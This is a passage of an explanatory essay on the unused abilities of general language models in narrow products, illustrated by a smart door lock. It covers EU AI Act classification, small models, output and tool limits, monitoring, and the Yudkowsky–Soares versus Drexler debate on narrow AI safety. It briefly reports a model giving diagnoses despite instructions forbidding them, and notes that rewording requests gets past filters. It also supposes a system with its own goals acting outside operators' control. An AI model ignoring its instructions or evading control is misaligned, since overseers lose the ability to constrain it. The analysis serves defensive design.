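The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but those for high-risk systems have not started. They were due on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. This amending regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to National Law Review. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law. The Commission's guidelines are still unfinished, and Secure Privacy's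 *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) describes them as non-binding and expects a final version by the end of 2026.

### When somebody changes the purpose

If an employer installs the lock at an office and rewrites its prompt so that the model also scores each worker's punctuality for the annual review, the employer takes on all of a provider's duties. Evaluating workers is a high-risk use under Annex III, and under Article 25, anyone who changes an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. Moving the scoring into a separate program wouldn't change this, because the Commission's draft treats connected components that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system. The exemption for minor or preparatory tasks wouldn't apply, since it excludes systems that profile people.

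The lock maker is no longer the provider of that particular system. It must still give the employer technical documentation, a list of known limitations and failures, and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn the lock into a high-risk system. One sentence in the manual can be enough for this exemption. The exemption is fair to a maker who never wanted the lock to judge employees, but it may leave the employer, who probably knows least about the model, to assess it alone.

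CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a more likely example. Microsoft might forbid customers from using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, and an employee might use it to screen CVs anyway. The employee's company could then become the provider of a high-risk system without realizing it. Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb".

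The capability overhang makes such a change easy. A company with conventional software would have to buy or write a program to screen CVs, and somebody would probably consult the legal department. A general model can already screen CVs, so an employee can start using it for that by typing a sentence. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns operators to anticipate such changes and notes that the purpose of a general-purpose system is harder to discern in the first place.

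Sellers of general-purpose systems may not be able to avoid the problem just by disclaiming risky uses in their terms of service. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the Commission's draft as presuming that a broadly marketed system has high-risk purposes unless its provider has consistently excluded them in all the relevant documents. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* points out that classification depends partly on how the provider presents the system. So two companies could sell identical locks but have different duties if one advertises door control and the other advertises an assistant for anything that comes up in the building.

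Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses when a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one. The threshold is a third of the computing used for the original training. Fine-tuning on ten thousand door requests of 500 tokens each would use 5 million tokens. If the original model was trained on 10 trillion, the fine-tuning takes about 0.00005% as much computing. A lock maker will never come close to the threshold, so the duties that depend on the model's capabilities stay with the original developer.

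### Intended use in US medical-device law

US rules on medical devices also start from purpose, but regulators can consider more than the maker's own documents. The federal regulation 21 CFR 801.4 defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labeling. The FDA can infer this intent from the company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which it is sold. But the FDA can't conclude that a company intends a new use solely because the company knows doctors use its authorized device that way.

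The difference would matter for a tool like the one in Weissman and colleagues' experiment, where the instructions forbade specific diagnoses in an emergency but the model gave them anyway. If only the documents counted, the tool would be an office aid. Under an objective test, a regulator could argue that a product whose design regularly produces diagnoses is for diagnosing, though the company could fairly reply that it had tried to prevent this. Neither approach makes a product a medical device just because its model has some medical knowledge. Otherwise, nearly every product with a large language model inside, including the lock, would be a medical device.

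### The door with a keypad and the door with a camera

A plain keypad that compares four digits with a stored number is probably outside the AI Act altogether. Article 3 defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output, and a fixed comparison written by a programmer doesn't do that. If the maker adds a language model to deal with couriers and other visitors who have no code, the product becomes an AI system, but letting people into an apartment building isn't one of the uses in Annex III. The maker would have to make sure that visitors know they are talking to a machine, and little else. (AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery can also be high-risk by a separate route, so a maker of heavy powered doors should check that.)

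Face recognition is harder to classify. *Annex III* includes remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. It excludes biometric verification, which only confirms that a person is who they claim to be. A door that recognizes any of 80 residents doesn't fit neatly into either category. It must compare each face with up to 80 others, and Article 3 describes verification as one-to-one.

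According to the European Commission's *Biometrics* page, a system that scans faces at the entrance to a home or residential area isn't high-risk under this heading if the people in its database agreed to register and deliberately present themselves at the door. The Commission interprets active involvement broadly. A stadium gate that checks for banned fans is also outside the category because people have to step up to the camera, although the banned fans presumably never agreed to be in the database.

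Other uses of the same camera would be high-risk. One of the Commission's examples is a system that identifies a suspected burglar from a security camera on private property. Another is a call-center system that infers from customers' voices whether they are angry, which counts as emotion recognition. A general model that handles pictures could probably judge from a visitor's face whether he is angry, with no extra training. As long as that ability is only part of the overhang, it has no effect on the lock's classification. If the maker's brochure promises that the lock will detect angry visitors, the lock becomes a high-risk system, even though nobody has changed the camera or the model. (EU data-protection law has its own requirements for facial data in either case.)

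The Act therefore gives a deployer good reason to control what the product is for, but little guidance on how much unused ability to leave in it.

### Choosing a smaller model

One option is to choose a less capable model. Belcak and colleagues (2025), who work at the chip maker Nvidia, argue for this in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. They point out that an agent typically uses elaborate prompts to restrict a large general model to a small part of what it can do, and they think a small model fine-tuned for those prompts would often be enough. They call a model small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device quickly enough to serve one user, which in 2025 included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

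"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates how many of the calls to large models in three open-source agents could go to specialized small ones. It gives about 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates the staff of a software company, 40% for Open Operator, which automates office workflows, and 70% for Cradle, which operates a computer by looking at the screen and simulating clicks. These percentages are judgments based on what the model does in each agent and which parts look routine. The paper doesn't report a trial in which anyone replaced the calls. The calls it would leave to large models involve things like debugging, long conversations and software that behaves unexpectedly.

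The cost argument has better support. Belcak and colleagues estimate that running a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion. They acknowledge the serious objection that a company renting out one large model can keep its machines busy all day, while a specialized model may sit idle most of the time. They consider the question open. Nvidia's commercial interest is unclear, since it sells chips for both data centers and smaller devices, but two of the small model families that Belcak and colleagues praise are its own.

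A cheaper model saves very little on one door. If 20 visitors a day arrive without a code and each takes 1,000 tokens, the lock uses 7.3 million tokens a year. At an assumed price of $2 per million, that costs $14.60, and a model 10 to 30 times cheaper would cost between 49 cents and $1.46. A company with 100,000 doors would save more than $1.3 million a year, enough to pay for some engineers.

Such a company would also find it easier to make the switch. Belcak and colleagues suggest recording the large model's calls, removing personal information, grouping similar requests and fine-tuning a small model on each group, with 10,000 to 100,000 examples as a rule of thumb. One door with 20 such visitors a day would need 500 days to collect 10,000 examples, while a thousand doors would need half a day. (The recordings would be of strangers explaining why they want to enter somebody's home, so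 removing the personal information might be the hardest step.)

A small model can still have a large overhang. Much of Belcak and colleagues' evidence that small models are good enough is that they match older large ones at general tasks. For example, the paper reports that models of up to 1.7 billion parameters match 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier. As small models improve, they become good enough for more jobs and bring more unused ability to each one. Independent results from 2026 support this. Sharma and colleagues' system for answering questions about orbits, for example, needed only an 8-billion-parameter model and some reference documents. If a lock maker switched to that model to save money, the model in its locks could still be able to plan an orbital transfer.

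Lei and colleagues found that small models also tend to be worse at keeping to a prompt, so a maker who chooses one shouldn't rely on instructions to contain its remaining capabilities. A model trained from scratch by distillation on door requests alone would be narrower, judging by Lee and colleagues' experiments, but it costs more to make and would have trouble with visitors unlike those in its training data.

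Belcak and colleagues recommend that systems that need general conversation use small models by default and a large one for difficult cases. This would work well for honest visitors but less well for controlling an overhang, because the small model would also pass difficult requests about unrelated subjects, such as satellites, to the large one. The maker would have to train the small model to refuse irrelevant requests and pass on only those that are about the door and hard to understand.

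### Limiting what surrounds the model

Restricting the outputs usually takes less work than changing the model. In an afternoon, a programmer can make the code around the lock's model accept two answers and discard everything else. But the lock then can't explain a refusal, so a courier at the wrong entrance won't learn from it that the right one is around the corner. The maker could restore some of this ability by letting the model choose from ten prewritten messages. Restricting the outputs also doesn't prevent errors in the lock's main job, since the model can still choose the wrong one of its two answers.

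Removing tools works in a similar way. A lock doesn't need a web browser or a program that runs code, and the divorce counseling app with a map service shows how easily a tool can stay connected because nobody thought to remove it. A deployer who wants a building's lock to check delivery bookings could provide a single function that takes a booking number and returns "expected" or "not expected". A programmer would then have to add support for each new kind of booking, which general models were supposed to make unnecessary.

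Cutting off the network is more drastic. The maker can no longer rent a model, so the lock has to contain one, and somebody has to visit the building to update the residents' list or fix a fault. A thief who takes the lock from the outside of the building also gets the model's file. With a rented model, the file stays in the developer's data center, and the thief gets only the password the lock uses to send requests, which the maker can cancel. The maker can remove most of the danger without disconnecting the lock if the lock's code sends requests to one address and gives the model no way to choose another. The lock can then still receive updates.

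A filter on requests requires an extra model call and blocks some legitimate visitors, and the experiments described earlier suggest that rewording a request will get past many filters. A filter adds little to a lock whose outputs are already fixed. It is more useful for products that have to answer in free text, such as the protein archive's help desk.

The maker can also use ordinary software instead of a model wherever the task allows it. Checking a resident's entry code, for example, doesn't require a language model. If software handles most entries this way, the model deals only with visitors and has fewer chances each day to make a mistake. Software can't replace the model for visitors because their requests are unpredictable.

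Finally, a deployer can accept the surplus capability and monitor its use. A lock could simply send an alert when someone makes more than three requests in a minute or mentions neither a resident nor a delivery. That would catch the visitor who tried to get it to work out an orbital transfer ten questions at a time. Somebody has to read the alerts, though, and keeping records of visitors raises privacy problems. Monitoring also works only after the fact, so while it is adequate for wasted requests, it makes less sense to rely on it alone when a product can do more before anyone looks, such as let in a burglar.

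### Whether a narrow job makes a powerful model safe

All these options assume that a deployer can make a general model safe by giving it a limited job. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dispute this for very capable systems in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They discuss a suggestion they had heard from senior people in AI to use a highly persuasive AI to convince politicians to ban dangerous AI development. Such a system would supposedly be safe because it would only talk.

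They reply that talking isn't a narrow task. To persuade people who are on their guard, a system would have to predict how they might react to many possible statements and find the few that would persuade them. It would need abilities general enough to think anything its listeners can think, and those abilities wouldn't be limited to conversation. They compare this to training an AI to drive red cars, which will also be able to drive blue ones. They also argue that if good arguments are enough to convince politicians, people can present those arguments today, but if it takes superhuman persuasion, the system already has a dangerous ability.

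They treat AI that does research on AI safety in the same way, because a system capable enough to help would already have to be trustworthy. A system that only writes mathematical proofs, which a simple program can check, might be safe. But they say nobody has given them a good answer when they ask which theorem would stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI. They suspect that narrow systems are rarely powerful enough to matter, and note that ChatGPT, unlike the chess computer Deep Blue, made people expect large economic changes.

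*Reframing Superintelligence*, by the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019), reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Drexler expects advanced AI to take the form of many specialized services, each with a limited task, and argues that making a system better at its task tends to make it worse at everything else, just as a car built for racing can't carry a busload of passengers. Unneeded abilities use memory and computing power, so a developer who takes that into account will remove them. Drexler adds that a system can't use information it has never received, and that developers can control what goes in and out of a system without understanding how it works inside.

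In an earlier report, *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) described a way to build such specialists. He imagines that developers already have a very powerful AI whose workings they don't understand. They use it to produce the most compact system that can still learn anything ("MDL" stands for minimum description length). Facts and vocabulary take up a lot of space and are easy to teach again, so the compact version would leave them out. The developers then teach copies of it only what each job requires, and give each copy a fixed format for questions and answers. Several specialists could work together on larger problems, though Drexler warns that the combined system may be risky even if each part is safe.

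Drexler's argument from cost has held up badly for simple products. In 2019 he wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. That is still true of a system built only for translation, but many companies now translate with general models that can at least attempt both tasks. They can do this because a company renting a general model shares the cost of its unneeded abilities with millions of other customers. The lock maker could save at most $14 a year per door by getting rid of them. Deployers will remove an overhang to save money or power only where the savings are large enough to notice, such as on a satellite with little power to spare or in a company with 100,000 locks.

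Drexler's argument from boundaries works much better for the door. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a lock that understands visitors needs a good deal of general ability. Drexler concedes in the 2015 report that it can be extraordinarily hard to judge what a system could infer from informal knowledge of the world, and a lock needs plenty of that knowledge. But the lock's model can act only by moving the bolt, so we can tell that it can't send an email even if we don't trust its intentions or know whether it has any.

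The boundary gives no such protection with persuasion, because the product's output is free text addressed to people, and harmful output looks just like useful output. A developer can't restrict the system to ten prewritten messages without giving up the product. Yudkowsky and Soares have a much better argument here, at least for a system as persuasive as the one they imagine.

Some research suits Drexler's specialized services well, such as writing proofs for an automatic checker or designing a wing for a simulator to test, because the output has a fixed form and a computer can check it. Much other research is harder to fit into this form. A system that runs experiments needs tools, and a proposal for a new technology may be too complicated for anyone to judge whether it is safe to build. Drexler would split such work among specialized systems and have other systems review it. That seems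 worth trying, but his warning about combinations applies here too, and he acknowledges "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

The two sides also mean different things by a safe system. Drexler says that broad knowledge is compatible with a narrow task and can even improve performance, as in translation, so his view does not require removing the overhang. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a system that has its own goals and notices that it could pursue them better outside its operators' control. Without such goals, a model's spare abilities are dangerous mainly because people could misuse them, and limits on outputs and tools deal with much of that danger. A deployer would want those limits even more for a model that had such goals, but could be much less confident that they would hold.

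### Reasons to keep the surplus

An extra ability isn't always a fault, because the lock maker can't know in advance which abilities the job will need. One visitor might explain in Polish that he has come to read the gas meter, and another might hold up a note from a resident who is in the hospital. A model trained only on ordinary door requests would probably keep both out.

Emergencies are the best example. If someone shouts into the microphone that a man on the third floor has stopped breathing, a general model will recognize the emergency, which a keypad can't do. But a model that can only open the door or keep it shut can't do much with that information, and faking an emergency is an obvious way to get into a building. A third output, "call the caretaker", would let the lock respond without having to decide by itself whether to believe the person.

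Keeping spare ability also makes a product easier to change. When the building installs parcel lockers or a new resident needs the lock to admit visitors using sign language, the owner of a general model may only have to edit the prompt or add a camera. The maker of a specialized model would have to collect examples and retrain it. A maker who advertises this advantage should do so carefully, because an employer can just as easily turn a lock into a system for judging employees.

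Most of these benefits come from language and common sense, and none from orbital mechanics. Engineers can't yet reliably separate the useful abilities from the rest, so in practice a maker must either keep some unneeded abilities or lose some that users will need.

### Three designs for one door

Suppose an apartment building has 20 visitors a day without a code, and one of them has no business being there. In all three designs, residents use a keypad that runs on fixed code. The designs differ in what happens to everyone else:

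- In the keypad design, a caretaker talks to every visitor over an intercom.
- In the small-model design, a model with a few billion parameters runs inside the lock without a network connection, and can open the door, keep it shut or call the caretaker.
- In the large-model design, the lock sends requests to a rented model, which can also write on a screen and search the web.

The caretaker spends three minutes on each visitor and earns $25 an hour, so each conversation costs $1.25. Assume that the small model refers five visitors a day to the caretaker and the large one refers one. Assume also that, if the models decided every case themselves, the small one would admit one intruder in 20 and the large one would admit one in 50. These figures are invented, and a real building should replace them with its own.

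| | Keypad and caretaker | Small model, three outputs | Large model, screen and web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caretaker's time per year | $9,125 | $2,281 | $456 |
| Cost of running the model | None | A more expensive lock | About $15 a year |
| Intruders the model admits per year | None | Up to 18 | Up to 7 |
| What a visitor can get beyond entry | Nothing | At most 1.6 bits per request | Most of what a chatbot with web search can do |
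| What a thief can take | A keypad | A small general model | A password that the maker can cancel |
| Status under the EU AI Act | Probably not an AI system | AI system, not high-risk | AI system, not high-risk |

The intruders are a bigger problem than the overhang. Most residents would worry far more about seven or 18 strangers a year in the hallway than about a lock that can answer physics questions, and a maker that spent its whole safety budget on suppressing off-topic answers would have its priorities wrong. The caretaker will sometimes be fooled too, but a building with only two such visitors a day would pay $912 a year for the caretaker's time and have little reason to buy either model.

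The small-model and large-model designs have the same status under the Act, although a visitor can get far more out of the large one. Extracting a three-digit answer would take at least seven requests with three outputs, some of which would summon the caretaker, but only one request with the screen.

The difference comes mostly from the screen and the web search, so the maker can remove it and still use the better model. If the large rented model had only the small model's three outputs, a visitor could get no more out of it than out of the small one. It would still admit fewer intruders and need less of the caretaker's time, and a thief would find no model inside the lock. It would need a network connection, and the keypad and intercom would have to keep working when that failed. For a building with 20 such visitors a day, this fourth design looks better than either of the other two that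 use a model, if the caretaker handles enough of the doubtful cases to keep the number of intruders acceptable.
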